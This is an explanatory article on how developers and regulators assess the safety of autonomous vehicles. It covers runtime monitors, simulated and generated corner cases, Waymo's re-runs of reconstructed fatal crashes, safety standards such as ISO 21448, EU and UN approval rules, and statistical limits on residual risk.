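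Developers need to measure the monitor on the model's actual misses, because multiplying the two miss rates works only if the failures are independent. If the model misses 1 pedestrian in 100 and the monitor independently fails to flag 1 unusual image in 10, 1 pedestrian in 1,000 goes unnoticed. But the monitor may perform worst on the same pedestrians that the model misses, especially if both use the same features. If it flags only 30% of the model's misses, 7 pedestrians in 1,000 go unnoticed.

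Those misses should include kinds of input that the developers did not use to train the monitor or set its threshold. For example, they could keep all animals out of development and then test whether the monitor responds to a deer. SMIRK's separate verification figures showed a weakness that had not appeared in the internal test. The number of cases also affects how precisely developers can estimate the monitor's detection rate. If a monitor catches 60 of 100 independent errors, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate is about 50% to 69%.

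To test the monitor on hazards that nobody has thought of, developers can leave it unchanged and check whether it raises the alarm in time for each new hazard the fleet meets. They would have to find these hazards without relying on the monitor's alarms, because reviewing only the drives with alarms would never reveal the hazards it missed. They could use collisions, complaints and a random sample of recordings instead.

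## Do synthetic and simulated corner cases count as safety evidence?

Developers can simulate an overturned trailer instead of waiting for a fleet to meet one, and can repeat the encounter thousands of times, in rain or at night, without endangering anyone. A failure in simulation is a good reason to look for a fault in the software. A pass is weaker evidence, because the simulated trailer, sensors or traffic may differ from real ones. Neither result shows how often the vehicle would fail on the road, since that also depends on how often it meets overturned trailers.

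### Four ways to create a corner case

The simplest way to create a synthetic corner case is to edit a real image, either by pasting in an object or by having a generative model draw one. The road, light and traffic remain real, and developers can compare the software's output with and without the object. But if the software brakes, the next recorded image still shows the view from a car that kept going. The object will also be missing from the lidar data unless developers add it there too.

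A game-like engine, such as CARLA, starts from three-dimensional models of roads, vehicles and people. At each time step, it calculates what the cameras and lidar would register, passes this to the driving software, and moves the simulated vehicle according to the software's commands. Developers know the exact position of every object, but someone has to model everything that matters, including how a wet coat reflects a laser pulse.

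Developers can also rebuild a recorded drive in three dimensions and alter it. One method, Gaussian splatting, represents the scene as many small, semi-transparent blobs and adjusts their positions, shapes and colours until the rendered views match the recorded images. Waymo (2026) points out that such scenes break down visually when the simulated route departs too far from the recorded one, because the cameras never recorded what would come into view.

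Waymo's alternative is to generate scenes with a learned model, the Waymo World Model. Waymo adapted it from Genie 3, a general model that Google DeepMind trained on very many varied videos, so that it produces lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can control a scene through the vehicle's driving actions, the layout of the road and traffic, or a written prompt. They can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation with lidar.

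| Source | What comes from real recordings | Do the vehicle's actions change what happens next? |
|---|---|---|
| Edited image | everything except the added object | no |
| Game-like engine | at most, measurements used to build the models | yes |
| Rebuilt drive | the scene and the original movements of other road users | yes, near the recorded route |
| Learned world | the training videos and sometimes the start of the scene | yes |

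Waymo's examples of generated scenes include a tornado, a lion and a pedestrian dressed as a T-rex. The fleet may never have recorded an elephant with its lidar, so the simulated lidar data for one is an estimate based on videos of elephants and lidar data for other things. Waymo's announcement includes no measurements of how closely the generated data matches real data. Engineers could easily check this for parked cars, but the model is most useful for things they have no recordings of. They could partly test it by leaving the fleet's recordings of a rare object out of the model's training, then comparing how the driving software responds to the real and generated versions.

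One of the examples, from February 2026, is a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in the still water. Two months later, a Waymo vehicle detected water on a flooded 40 mph road and kept driving. Generating a flood scene does not show that the software can handle a flood, and a flooded cul-de-sac may not test the same decision as a faster flooded road.

### Hazards edited into real scenes

*ExceptionDrive*, the benchmark in which seven planners drove into the hazard area in 78% to 92% of cases, consists of edited images. Its creators defined 21 types of hazard, such as a pedestrian emerging from a hidden spot or a collapsed road surface, and added them to scenes from nuScenes:

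1. A vision-language model checked which of the 850 scenes suited which hazards. Of the 17,850 combinations, 3,446 were suitable.
2. An image-editing model added the hazard to each camera view in which it would be visible and left the rest of the scene alone.
3. A vision-language model reviewed the results and kept 3,181. People checked 168 of these and approved 163.
4. The creators marked the hazard on the ground as a four-sided area.

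The human driver's path may run through the new hazard, so it can no longer serve as the correct answer. Instead, a planner fails if its planned path enters the marked area. A second score rates the path's distance from the area, from 0 if it enters to 100 if it keeps a full safe distance. On this score, the best planner averaged 21.0 and the worst 4.9. Adding the hazard shifted the planned paths by only 1.3 to 2.2 metres on average, and the planner with the largest shift still entered the area in 79% of cases.

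One possible explanation is that the planners mostly extrapolated the vehicle's past movement, which was the same with and without the hazard. Xu and colleagues had noted this shortcut on nuScenes. Another explanation is that the planners did not process the edited hazards as they would real ones, even though people found nearly all the edits convincing.

The failure rates are strong evidence that these planners often respond badly to a visible hazard. They do not show that four out of five such encounters would end in a crash, because the benchmark scores a single plan, whereas a moving vehicle would replan a fraction of a second later.

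In another of the benchmark's tests, a language model chose a general strategy, such as slowing down or stopping. Its answers were acceptable in 52% of cases, and in 71% when a second model first described the danger using the benchmark's own list of hazards. The improvement is evidence that a list helps with the hazards on it, but not much evidence about hazards that nobody has listed.

### Measuring the gap between simulation and reality

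A simulation can differ from reality in four main ways. The images may look wrong, the physics of the simulated sensors and car may be inaccurate, other road users may behave unrealistically, and developers may choose unrepresentative cases. More realistic images help only with the first problem.

In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) compared a one-sixteenth-scale electric car with a virtual copy on a matching track. They tested three lane-keeping networks while distorting the camera images in 19 ways, such as blur and fog, each at five strengths. In 58% of the 285 pairs of tests, the outcome was equally severe for both cars. It was worse for the physical car in 27% and for the virtual car in 15%. The physical car failed 25 (29%) of 86 tests that the virtual car passed.

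Poor images were probably only part of the cause. Without distortions, the two cars' steering commands were statistically indistinguishable, but the physical car's path was less smooth. Stocco and colleagues suggest that friction, battery voltage and delays in the mechanical parts may have contributed. Developers who compared only the networks' outputs would have wrongly concluded that the simulation was accurate.

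The simulator was sometimes also too pessimistic. When the researchers altered images to mislead the networks, the virtual car did worse than the physical car in 44% of 36 pairs and never did better. They believe real images are noisier and therefore harder to manipulate precisely.

These percentages are not a sound estimate for robotaxis. The car drove at about 3 mph with no traffic, and the virtual and physical versions used separately trained networks, so some of the difference between them may come from training.

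Results can also differ between simulators. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020), Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues tested a system that warns drivers about pedestrians in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. In each scenario, one person crossed a straight road. A search algorithm varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's position, direction and speed to find scenarios in which the car hit or nearly hit a pedestrian the system had not detected.

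The algorithm found 229 unsafe scenarios in PreScan, but only 78 of them (34%) were also unsafe in Pro-SiVIC. Of the 236 unsafe scenarios it found in Pro-SiVIC, 212 (90%) were also unsafe in PreScan. Of the 151 PreScan scenarios that were safe in Pro-SiVIC, 106 were not even near misses there, because the car and pedestrian did not come as close. In the other 45, the system detected the pedestrian it had missed in PreScan. Differences in movement therefore mattered more than differences in detection, even in this very simple scene. The only clear pattern in both simulators was that the system failed when the car was travelling at 72 km/h or more.

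Borg and colleagues recommend using several simulators. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) supports this for lane keeping. It combined two simulators, prioritizing failures that occurred in both, and predicted failures in a detailed virtual copy of a car better than either simulator did alone. But agreement between simulators is weaker evidence than agreement with a physical test, since all the simulators may omit the same thing.

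### Simulated drivers who rarely make mistakes

Other road users are hard to simulate because their most dangerous actions are rare in the data. Many simulators predict a typical acceleration for each driver and add random variation from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). This works for ordinary driving, but extreme braking or swerving almost never occurs in the simulation.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, proposed a different distribution. They trained a neural network to predict a vehicle's acceleration 0.2 seconds ahead, along with a standard deviation, and measured how far the real acceleration was from the prediction. Let *δ* be the share of moments at which the difference exceeds *s* predicted standard deviations. In recordings from the United States, Europe and China, they found that

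*s* = *a*(*δ*<sup>*k*</sup> − 1), or equivalently *δ* = (1 + *s*/*a*)<sup>1/*k*</sup>,

where *a* is positive and sets the scale, and *k* is negative and sets how quickly large deviations become rare. With *a* = 5 and *k* = −0.21, which are typical of their results, 3.7% of deviations exceed 5 standard deviations. Under the standard Gaussian, the share would be about 1 in 1.7 million.

Part of this difference probably arises because the network seems to predict standard deviations that are too small. The fitted curve has a standard deviation of about 2.2 instead of 1, and a Gaussian that wide would put 2.3% of deviations beyond 5 predicted standard deviations. Further out, the shape of the curve matters much more. At 20 predicted standard deviations, the power law gives about 1 in 2,100, while even the wider Gaussian gives practically zero.

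Chen and colleagues then simulated traffic. With Gaussian variation, human drivers had no crashes in 35.3 million simulated miles, whereas the real rate of about 2 per million miles would have produced about 71. With the power law, the human drivers had 3.1 crashes per million miles. Automated vehicles had 1.3, compared with a reference range of 0.6 to 1.0.

Neither power-law rate differed significantly from the real one, but this is a weak test. The reported statistics imply that the figure for human drivers comes from only about four to six simulated crashes, so the underlying rate could easily be half or twice that figure. The experiment gives much stronger evidence against the Gaussian model than for the power law. The simulated crashes were also all collisions between moving vehicles, so even a perfect match would not validate the simulator for crashes involving pedestrians or fallen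 cargo.

### Three claims that simulation might support

Developers can use a simulated corner case to support three claims, and each needs more evidence than the one before:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The system can fail in this kind of case | One failure, and a check that the simulator did not cause it |
| The system handles this kind of case | Many varied runs, and physical evidence that the simulator reveals real failures |
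| The system fails at this rate on the road | The same for every kind of case that matters, and the exposure to each |

Simulation is best at supporting the first claim. If a simulated vehicle hits a pedestrian, engineers can examine the recorded labels and predictions to find out why. A rule that erases an object's history when its label changes, like the one in Uber's software, is a fault even if the simulated pedestrian looks unrealistic. But if the software missed the pedestrian because of a flaw in the rendering, the failure may never occur on a road. Repeating the case on a track can show whether the rendering was the cause.

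Running more simulations cannot correct an error that all the runs share. Suppose the software passes 10,000 independent simulated encounters with debris. By the rule of three, we can be 95% confident that it fails in at most 0.03% of simulated encounters. The limit for real encounters depends on what share of real failures would also occur in simulation. If at least half would, the limit is 0.06%, but if only 1 in 100 would, it is 3%.

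Developers can estimate the share of real failures that a simulator reproduces by simulating cases in which the real vehicle failed. If the simulator reproduces five out of five independent failures, it probably reproduces more than half of such failures, because otherwise it would have had at most about a 3% chance of reproducing all five. The result applies only to similar failures. If all five involved late braking, they provide no evidence that the simulator would reproduce a failure to detect a thin chain.

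Physical tests are expensive, so Stocco and colleagues suggest physically repeating the simulated passes in which the network was least certain. In their experiment, repeating 42 of the 86 passes would have revealed 21 of the 25 physical failures. The other 4 were among the 44 skipped passes, so the method saves time but can miss failures.

As with any test set, developers have to keep some simulated cases out of development. Even these held-out cases may share visual quirks with the cases engineers used to adjust the software if the same model generated both.

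### Why simulated failures do not give a road failure rate

For the third claim, developers have to combine the chance of failure with exposure. If the vehicle meets situations of kind *i* at a rate of *λ*<sub>*i*</sub> per mile, and fails in a share *p*<sub>*i*</sub> of them, then

failures per mile = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *λ*<sub>*i*</sub>*p*<sub>*i*</sub>.

Simulation provides evidence about *p*<sub>*i*</sub>, and only for kinds that someone thought to simulate. Suppose a developer simulates three kinds and takes the number of encounters from fleet records:

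| Kind of situation | Encounters per 100 million miles | Chance of failure in each | Failures per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 |
| Large debris in the lane | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 |
| Overturned trailer | 10 | 1 in 100 | 0.1 |

The total is 0.3 failures per 100 million miles. If the vehicle actually meets overturned trailers ten times as often, the total rises to 1.2, even though the simulation results are the same. Suppose it also meets a fourth kind of situation 10 times per 100 million miles and fails in 1 of every 5 encounters. That would add 2 failures, but the developer would not know to include this situation in the total.

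Even *p*<sub>*i*</sub> depends partly on exposure, because it is an average over different versions of a situation. If the vehicle fails only when a trailer lies across the road at night, its average failure rate depends on how many of the trailers it meets lie that way at night. A simulator that chooses positions and times at random will usually produce a different average from real driving. In *ExceptionDrive*, conflicts over signals and traffic rules make up only 3.6% of cases because few of the original scenes had a suitable layout. The average over the benchmark therefore reflects which hazards were easy to add to the scenes.

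The simulator that Chen and colleagues built took the exposure to ordinary traffic from recorded driving and the frequency of extreme actions from the fitted formula, so it is not an exception, even though it produced crash rates directly.

The same problem affects simulated mileage. Waymo says its software drives billions of miles in virtual worlds. A billion simulated miles without a death would give an upper limit of 0.3 deaths per 100 million miles, well below the human rate, but the limit would apply only to the simulated traffic.

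### Waymo's re-runs of fatal crashes

Developers can make simulation more convincing by taking the cases from an outside record. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, started with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. Chandler is part of the area where Waymo was already running a robotaxi service. They obtained records for 92 of the crashes and kept 72, excluding cases such as those on roads with speed limits above 45 mph.

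An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes without knowing that Waymo was involved or planned to simulate them. Waymo then replaced one driver at a time with its own software. The researchers distinguished the initiator, whose unexpected action led to the crash, from the responder, who had to react to it.

A Waymo vehicle would often have been somewhere else at the time of the crash, for example because it would not have been speeding. To test the responder fairly, the researchers timed its approach so that it and the other party would collide if neither reacted. They started the vehicle far enough back that it could not yet detect the other party, and assumed that the other party would do nothing to avoid the crash. They ran each simulation five times and counted the worst result.

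| Waymo's role | Simulations | Avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

In all three unchanged crashes, another vehicle hit the Waymo vehicle from behind. In the four that became less severe, another vehicle turned left across its path. In one of these, Waymo's software reduced the impact speed from 39 to 13 mph, which lowered the estimated risk of serious injury from 11% to 0.7%. The vehicle avoided 20 of the 32 responder crashes without urgent braking or steering. Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) highlighted the 20 simulations involving a pedestrian or cyclist, in which the software avoided every crash.

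The set of crashes is small, so even with no failures in 20 simulations, the software could fail in up to 14% of similar cases. The 82% responder result has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 67% to 91%.

The perfect result for initiators is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because the human drivers had done things like running red lights or drifting out of their lanes, which Waymo's software is designed not to do. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that an automated vehicle may cause crashes in ways that people do not. A set of human crashes would not include such cases, for example a robotaxi pulling over with a woman underneath it.

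The comparison with the original responders also favours Waymo, because the set contains only crashes that a human driver failed to avoid. It leaves out the far more common dangerous situations that people handled well, and Waymo's software might have failed in some of those.

*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) compared Waymo's software with a model of a sober driver who is always watching the road. In 16 of the reconstructed conflicts, the software prevented 12 crashes and the model prevented 10. The software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, and the model by 84%. A difference of two crashes could easily be due to chance, but the model is a demanding standard, since no real person is always attentive.

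The 2021 simulation also simplified real driving by reproducing the sensors' average performance but not their occasional drops below it. Police reports rarely describe the surrounding traffic, so most simulations left out other cars that might have blocked the view or the escape route. Every crash with a recorded road condition happened on a dry road.

Waymo's later driving record is a rough check on the simulations, in which the software avoided most crashes at intersections but could not prevent other cars from hitting it from behind. Waymo reported that, on real streets up to June 2026, its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers would have had, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear crashes. The software has changed since 2021, and the record covers injuries instead of deaths. Still, the similar pattern is some evidence that the simulations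 captured the software's real strengths and weaknesses in common types of crash, though it doesn't support the generated scenarios with lions and tornadoes.

### Rules for validating simulators

Regulators now require manufacturers to show that their simulation tools are credible. The EU's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, has part of an annex on assessing the credibility of a "virtual toolchain", the set of simulation tools used to validate a vehicle. That part sets out what the assessment must consider and how the manufacturer must document it. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the regulation also sets criteria for judging the results manufacturers obtain with these tools. A UN regulation on driver assistance, also on EUR-Lex, includes an annex with almost the same title.

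On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted its first international regulation for fully driverless systems, numbered 185 in GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Manufacturers have to present a safety case and may rely on virtual tests only if they have validated the test environment (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). They must also combine simulation with track tests and trials on real roads (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026).

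A simulator that is credible for one purpose can be useless for another. The EU regulation's test scenarios include a vehicle cutting into the lane and a stationary obstacle that appears when the car ahead changes lanes. Manufacturers can stage both on a track and compare the results with simulation. But a good match would not show that the simulator accurately represents a flooded road or the lidar data from an elephant. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarizes a proposal from the same month, concerning a related draft UN regulation, that would require manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations.

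Validating a simulator does not show how often vehicles meet each hazard or which hazards are missing from the tests. The UN regulation requires manufacturers to monitor and report on their vehicles' performance in service. If manufacturers record ordinary encounters as well as failures, they can use the records to estimate exposure to each hazard and find new kinds of situations to simulate.

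## How should an assurance argument treat hazards that no test contains?

Although developers cannot write a test for a hazard that nobody has identified, they can measure how often the vehicle behaves dangerously, whatever the cause, and decide in advance what would make them take it off the road. Safety standards and regulations call for evidence of this kind, but mostly let developers judge how much is enough.

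### The four areas of ISO 21448

ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise without an equipment fault, for example because the software fails to perceive its surroundings correctly. ISO (2022) notes that such causes are particularly relevant to machine learning. The standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas, shown here with invented examples:

| | Vehicle behaves safely | Vehicle behaves dangerously |
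|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a cyclist whom the vehicle overtakes with plenty of room | Area 2: a low sun that hides a traffic light from the camera |
| Unknown | Area 4: a carnival float that the vehicle would pass safely | Area 3: a towed car facing sideways, if no engineer has considered one |

Engineers reduce area 2 by changing the design, and area 3 by searching for scenarios they had not considered. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) points out that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. One common scenario can carry more risk than many rare ones combined.

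The standard requires developers to evaluate known dangerous scenarios explicitly. For unknown ones, they must show that the residual risk "meets the acceptance criteria with sufficient confidence", and their tests must provide "sufficient coverage of the relevant scenario space". The standard does not define "sufficient". *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) counts 16 methods that the standard suggests for evaluating residual risk.

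An acceptance criterion can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate, or a principle, such as reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable. In *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) found that the SOTIF standard's clauses on hazards, triggering conditions and test strategy never require developers to quantify risk. The standard also leaves "hazardous behaviour" undefined, although its definition of a hazard depends on that term. Two developers could therefore both follow the standard and draw different conclusions from the same evidence.

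One requirement does protect small groups. Besides meeting the overall criterion, there must be no scenario known to the developers that could create an unreasonable risk "for specific road users". A detector that misses everyone pushing a bicycle would fail this requirement even if its average recall were high, but only if the developers had noticed the problem.

### From an accepted risk to a test distance

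If developers choose a numerical limit, they can calculate how far the vehicle has to drive without a failure. Let *A* be the highest acceptable rate of harm per mile and *α* the accepted chance of passing a system that exceeds it. The distance in the standard's example is

*τ* = −ln(*α*) / *A*.

With *α* = 0.05, this is the rule of three, *τ* ≈ 3/*A*. Developers can shorten the test by counting a dangerous behaviour instead of the harm it causes. Suppose they accept one injury per 100 million miles from needless emergency braking, and 1 in 100 such events injures someone. They can then accept one needless braking event per million miles, and the required test distance falls from 300 million miles to 3 million.

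Putze and colleagues object that several behaviours can lead to the same injury, so they have to share the limit. The 1 in 100 may also depend on the vehicle, for example on how closely other cars tend to follow it on the roads it chooses. They propose adding up every known route to a harm *H*:

*P*(*H*) ≤ Σ *P*(*T*) × *P*(*B* | *T*) × *P*(*E* | *B*, *T*) × *P*(*H* | *E*, *B*, *T*).

Here *T* is a triggering condition, *B* the dangerous behaviour that follows, and *E* the event in which that behaviour can cause harm. In the paper's example, ice slides off a truck and the car behind is too close or swerves into another lane. The formula assumes that harm comes only from combinations the developers have identified, so it leaves out area 3.

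Counting dangerous behaviours on the road avoids part of this problem. If a test fleet records every needless braking event, the count includes events with causes nobody has thought of. Developers need to know what the dangerous behaviour looks like, but not what triggers it. The drives still have to be representative, and the count would miss any behaviour nobody had thought to include, such as pulling over with a person under the vehicle.

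*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes how developers divide an overall limit into targets for separate classes of scenario. They can test many of these classes in simulation or on a track, but they cannot set a target for a class they don't know about. In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) reviewed ten ways to reduce the test distance, including simulation and Bayesian statistics. They judged that all had gaps or other substantial shortcomings and none could fully replace road testing.

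Practical limits also influence the required test distance. Betschinske and colleagues quote a draft of another standard, ISO/TS 5083, on systems that drive themselves but can prompt a person to take over. In the draft, the "appropriate" amount of road testing for these systems is about the same as for current driver assistance, although the statistical method would require far more.

### Requirements on the data

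UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, calls for a safety case (an assurance argument about safety) and monitoring for surprises after release. Putze and colleagues call ISO 21448 "rather sparse with requirements" by comparison. An assessor using UL 4600 must still judge whether the monitoring would reveal an unidentified hazard soon enough.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies to AI in road vehicles. According to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), it requires developers to validate the quality and coverage of their training and test data, and to monitor the AI component in use. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that the specification assumes developers have already converted the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into an error rate for the component. Without that error rate, they cannot tell how much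 data is enough. For example, demonstrating a recall of 99.9% takes about ten times as many pedestrians in the test data as demonstrating 99%.

AMLAS, a method from the University of York for assuring machine-learning components, requires evidence at every stage from data collection to deployment. Developers specify how completely the data must represent measurable features of the operating domain, such as lighting or the distance to a pedestrian. They also choose those features, so the data can meet the specification and still lack something important. The researchers who built SMIRK, the simulated braking system, followed AMLAS, but the monitor's trouble with a construction worker appeared only in their separate verification data.

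### How much residual risk do regulators accept?

In a footnote to its 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles, the European Commission suggests an indicative limit of 10<sup>−7</sup> deaths per hour of operation, or one per 10 million hours, for bringing vehicles to market. At 25 mph, that is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, a little over a third of the US rate for 2025. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport.

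By the rule of three, demonstrating this limit would take 30 million hours of driving without a death. At 25 mph, that is 750 million miles, nearly three times what Waymo's driverless fleet had covered by June 2026. No manufacturer could realistically drive that far before release, so the approval authority has to rely on other evidence.

The regulation also requires manufacturers to generate scenarios for "reasonably foreseeable critical situations", and advises them not to limit these to values found in existing databases. Its examples include animals, debris and pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. An engineer who worked through these examples would probably have found the gap in Uber's design. The regulation's specific performance rules are narrower, requiring a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h to avoid a clearly visible pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 km/h. Uber's car was travelling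 at about 71 km/h, so only the more general duties would apply in such a case.

The new UN rules require an automated system to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, UN News reports. The rules are Regulation No. 185 and a parallel technical regulation for countries with other approval systems. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) noted that the draft of the parallel regulation set no single numerical pass mark. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts of both regulations relied more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and in-service monitoring than on strict tests.

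Regulators are expected to audit whether a manufacturer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). For hazards that nobody could reasonably foresee, they will depend largely on monitoring.

As of early December 2026, Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July, and it will take effect six months later, in late January 2027, unless more than a fifth of those countries object.

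Governments are already discussing amendments. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in October the European Commission proposed an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. Such a plan could have helped during the San Francisco power cut. According to summaries on GlobalAutoRegs, the UK listed requirements that the regulation gives no specific method for assessing, and Japan began work on possible rules for end-to-end systems. In the United States, NHTSA is collecting comments until July 2027 on new voluntary guidance, with proposed chapters on safety cases and work zones. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) calls the UN rules a beginning, not "the definitive validation of this technology".

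### Repairing an argument about pedestrians

Finding 99.9% of pedestrians in a representative test set does not show that a detector is safe for pedestrians, because the ones it missed could all be wheelchair users. Calling the test set representative also means nothing until the developers name the streets and conditions it represents.

A better version, with invented figures, would state:

| Part of the claim | Repaired version |
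|---|---|
| Population | people who enter the path of a vehicle running software version 8, on dry streets in central Phoenix, by day or night, at up to 35 mph |
| Sample | 20,000 encounters chosen at random from drives not used in development, with at most one per drive |
| Success | the detector reports the person early enough for the vehicle to stop |
| All pedestrians | 20 misses in 20,000, so a miss rate of at most 0.15% with 95% confidence |
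| People pushing bicycles | no misses in 60, so a miss rate of at most 4.9% with 95% confidence |
| Excluded cases | rain, faster roads, people lying in the road, and separate claims about groups with fewer than 50 encounters, such as wheelchair users |
| Exposure | one person pushing a bicycle enters the vehicle's path every 100,000 miles, according to fleet records |
| Reason to withdraw | three missed people with bicycles in the next million miles |

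Each limit has a 5% risk of being too low, so the chance that at least one of the two is too low could be as high as 10%. The developers would also have to repeat the test, or justify not repeating it, whenever they changed the software.

The repaired claim is much weaker than "safe for pedestrians". Multiplying 4.9% by the exposure shows that the detector could miss a person pushing a bicycle once every 2 million miles. To support a stronger claim, the developers could test more such encounters or show that a second safeguard catches the misses. They would also need evidence about prediction and braking, because Uber's system detected Elaine Herzberg and the car still hit her.

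Some future encounters will be of kinds that the sample lacks. If 10 kinds of pedestrian encounter appear exactly once among the 20,000, the estimated probability that a future encounter is of an unseen kind (the missing mass) is 1 in 2,000. The average miss rate may not apply to encounters of unseen kinds, so the developers should report them as an unsupported part of the claim.

The reason to withdraw follows from the other figures. If they are right, the detector should miss an average of at most 0.49 people with bicycles per million miles, and the chance of three or more misses is at most about 1.3%. But misses do not appear in the detector's output, so staff have to find them in the recordings. A million miles at 25 mph produces 40,000 hours of video. Another model could select which parts to check, though it might miss the same people.

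### Do unknown hazards make every safety case worthless?

A safety case has to show that risk is acceptably low, not that it is zero, so it can succeed even though nobody can prove that the list of hazards it depends on is complete. A failure-free driving record also puts an upper bound on the plausible rate of harm from all causes combined, including causes nobody has identified.

The objection is more serious before release, when the record is short. Suppose a developer has driven 10 million supervised miles, and reviewers conclude that nobody would have died without the supervisor. The upper limit on the death rate is then 0.3 per million miles, about 27 times the human rate.

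Developers can respond by releasing the vehicle in stages. After *n* miles without a death, the expected number of deaths in the next *m* miles is at most about 3*m*/*n*, at the same 95% confidence level. If each stage is a tenth as long as all the earlier driving, this limit stays at 0.3 deaths per stage. The fleet would need 35 such stages to get from 10 million miles to the 272 million needed to show that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. But human drivers would cause only about 0.011 deaths in the first million-mile stage, so staging alone does not justify starting, and the developer needs other evidence that the vehicle's true death rate is far below the limit.

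Restricting the operating conditions can provide some protection against untested hazards. A lower top speed, for example, shortens the braking distance for any obstacle the vehicle detects, whether or not an engineer has thought of it. When a company later relaxes the restrictions, the vehicle may meet hazards for which its earlier record provides little evidence, such as the closed freeway lanes behind two of Waymo's 2026 recalls.

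Field monitoring limits how long a fault can continue. The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 added a clause on it, and developers have to define the monitoring process before release. Suppose a fault injures someone once every 10 million miles in a fleet that drives 50 million miles a quarter. The expected number of injuries is about 3.5 if the company takes nine weeks to withdraw the software, and about 0.05 if it takes one day.

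Companies can look for warning signs before anyone is injured. The European Commission tested possible signs on human driving data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 88.3%. This measure could reveal a vehicle that follows too closely, but not one that passes a stopped school bus on an otherwise empty road.

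Critics can reply that monitoring reveals hazards by exposing the public to them. Pedestrians and road workers have not agreed to take part, and a later correction does not help the first person injured. A woman died during Uber's tests in Tempe even though they had a fixed route, a human supervisor and continuous recording.

Developers can avoid some of this exposure by collecting data from cars that people drive. Reichenbächer and colleagues propose using sensor records from production cars to estimate how often each driving scenario occurs. Developers could also run new software on such recordings without letting it control a car. But they would not learn about hazards that the software's actions create, such as a robotaxi stopping where a human driver would continue.

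The critics are right that a promise to monitor a vehicle is not evidence that it is safe on its first day. That evidence has to come from hazard analysis, track tests, validated simulation and supervised driving. If, on that evidence, the expected harm is no higher than that of the human driving it replaces, release need not increase the overall danger to the public, although a particular group, such as road workers, may still face more. After release, monitoring protects people only if someone acts on the results. Companies should therefore set the conditions for withdrawal before release, and regulators need the power to enforce them, as California's DMV did when it took Waymo off the state's freeways.
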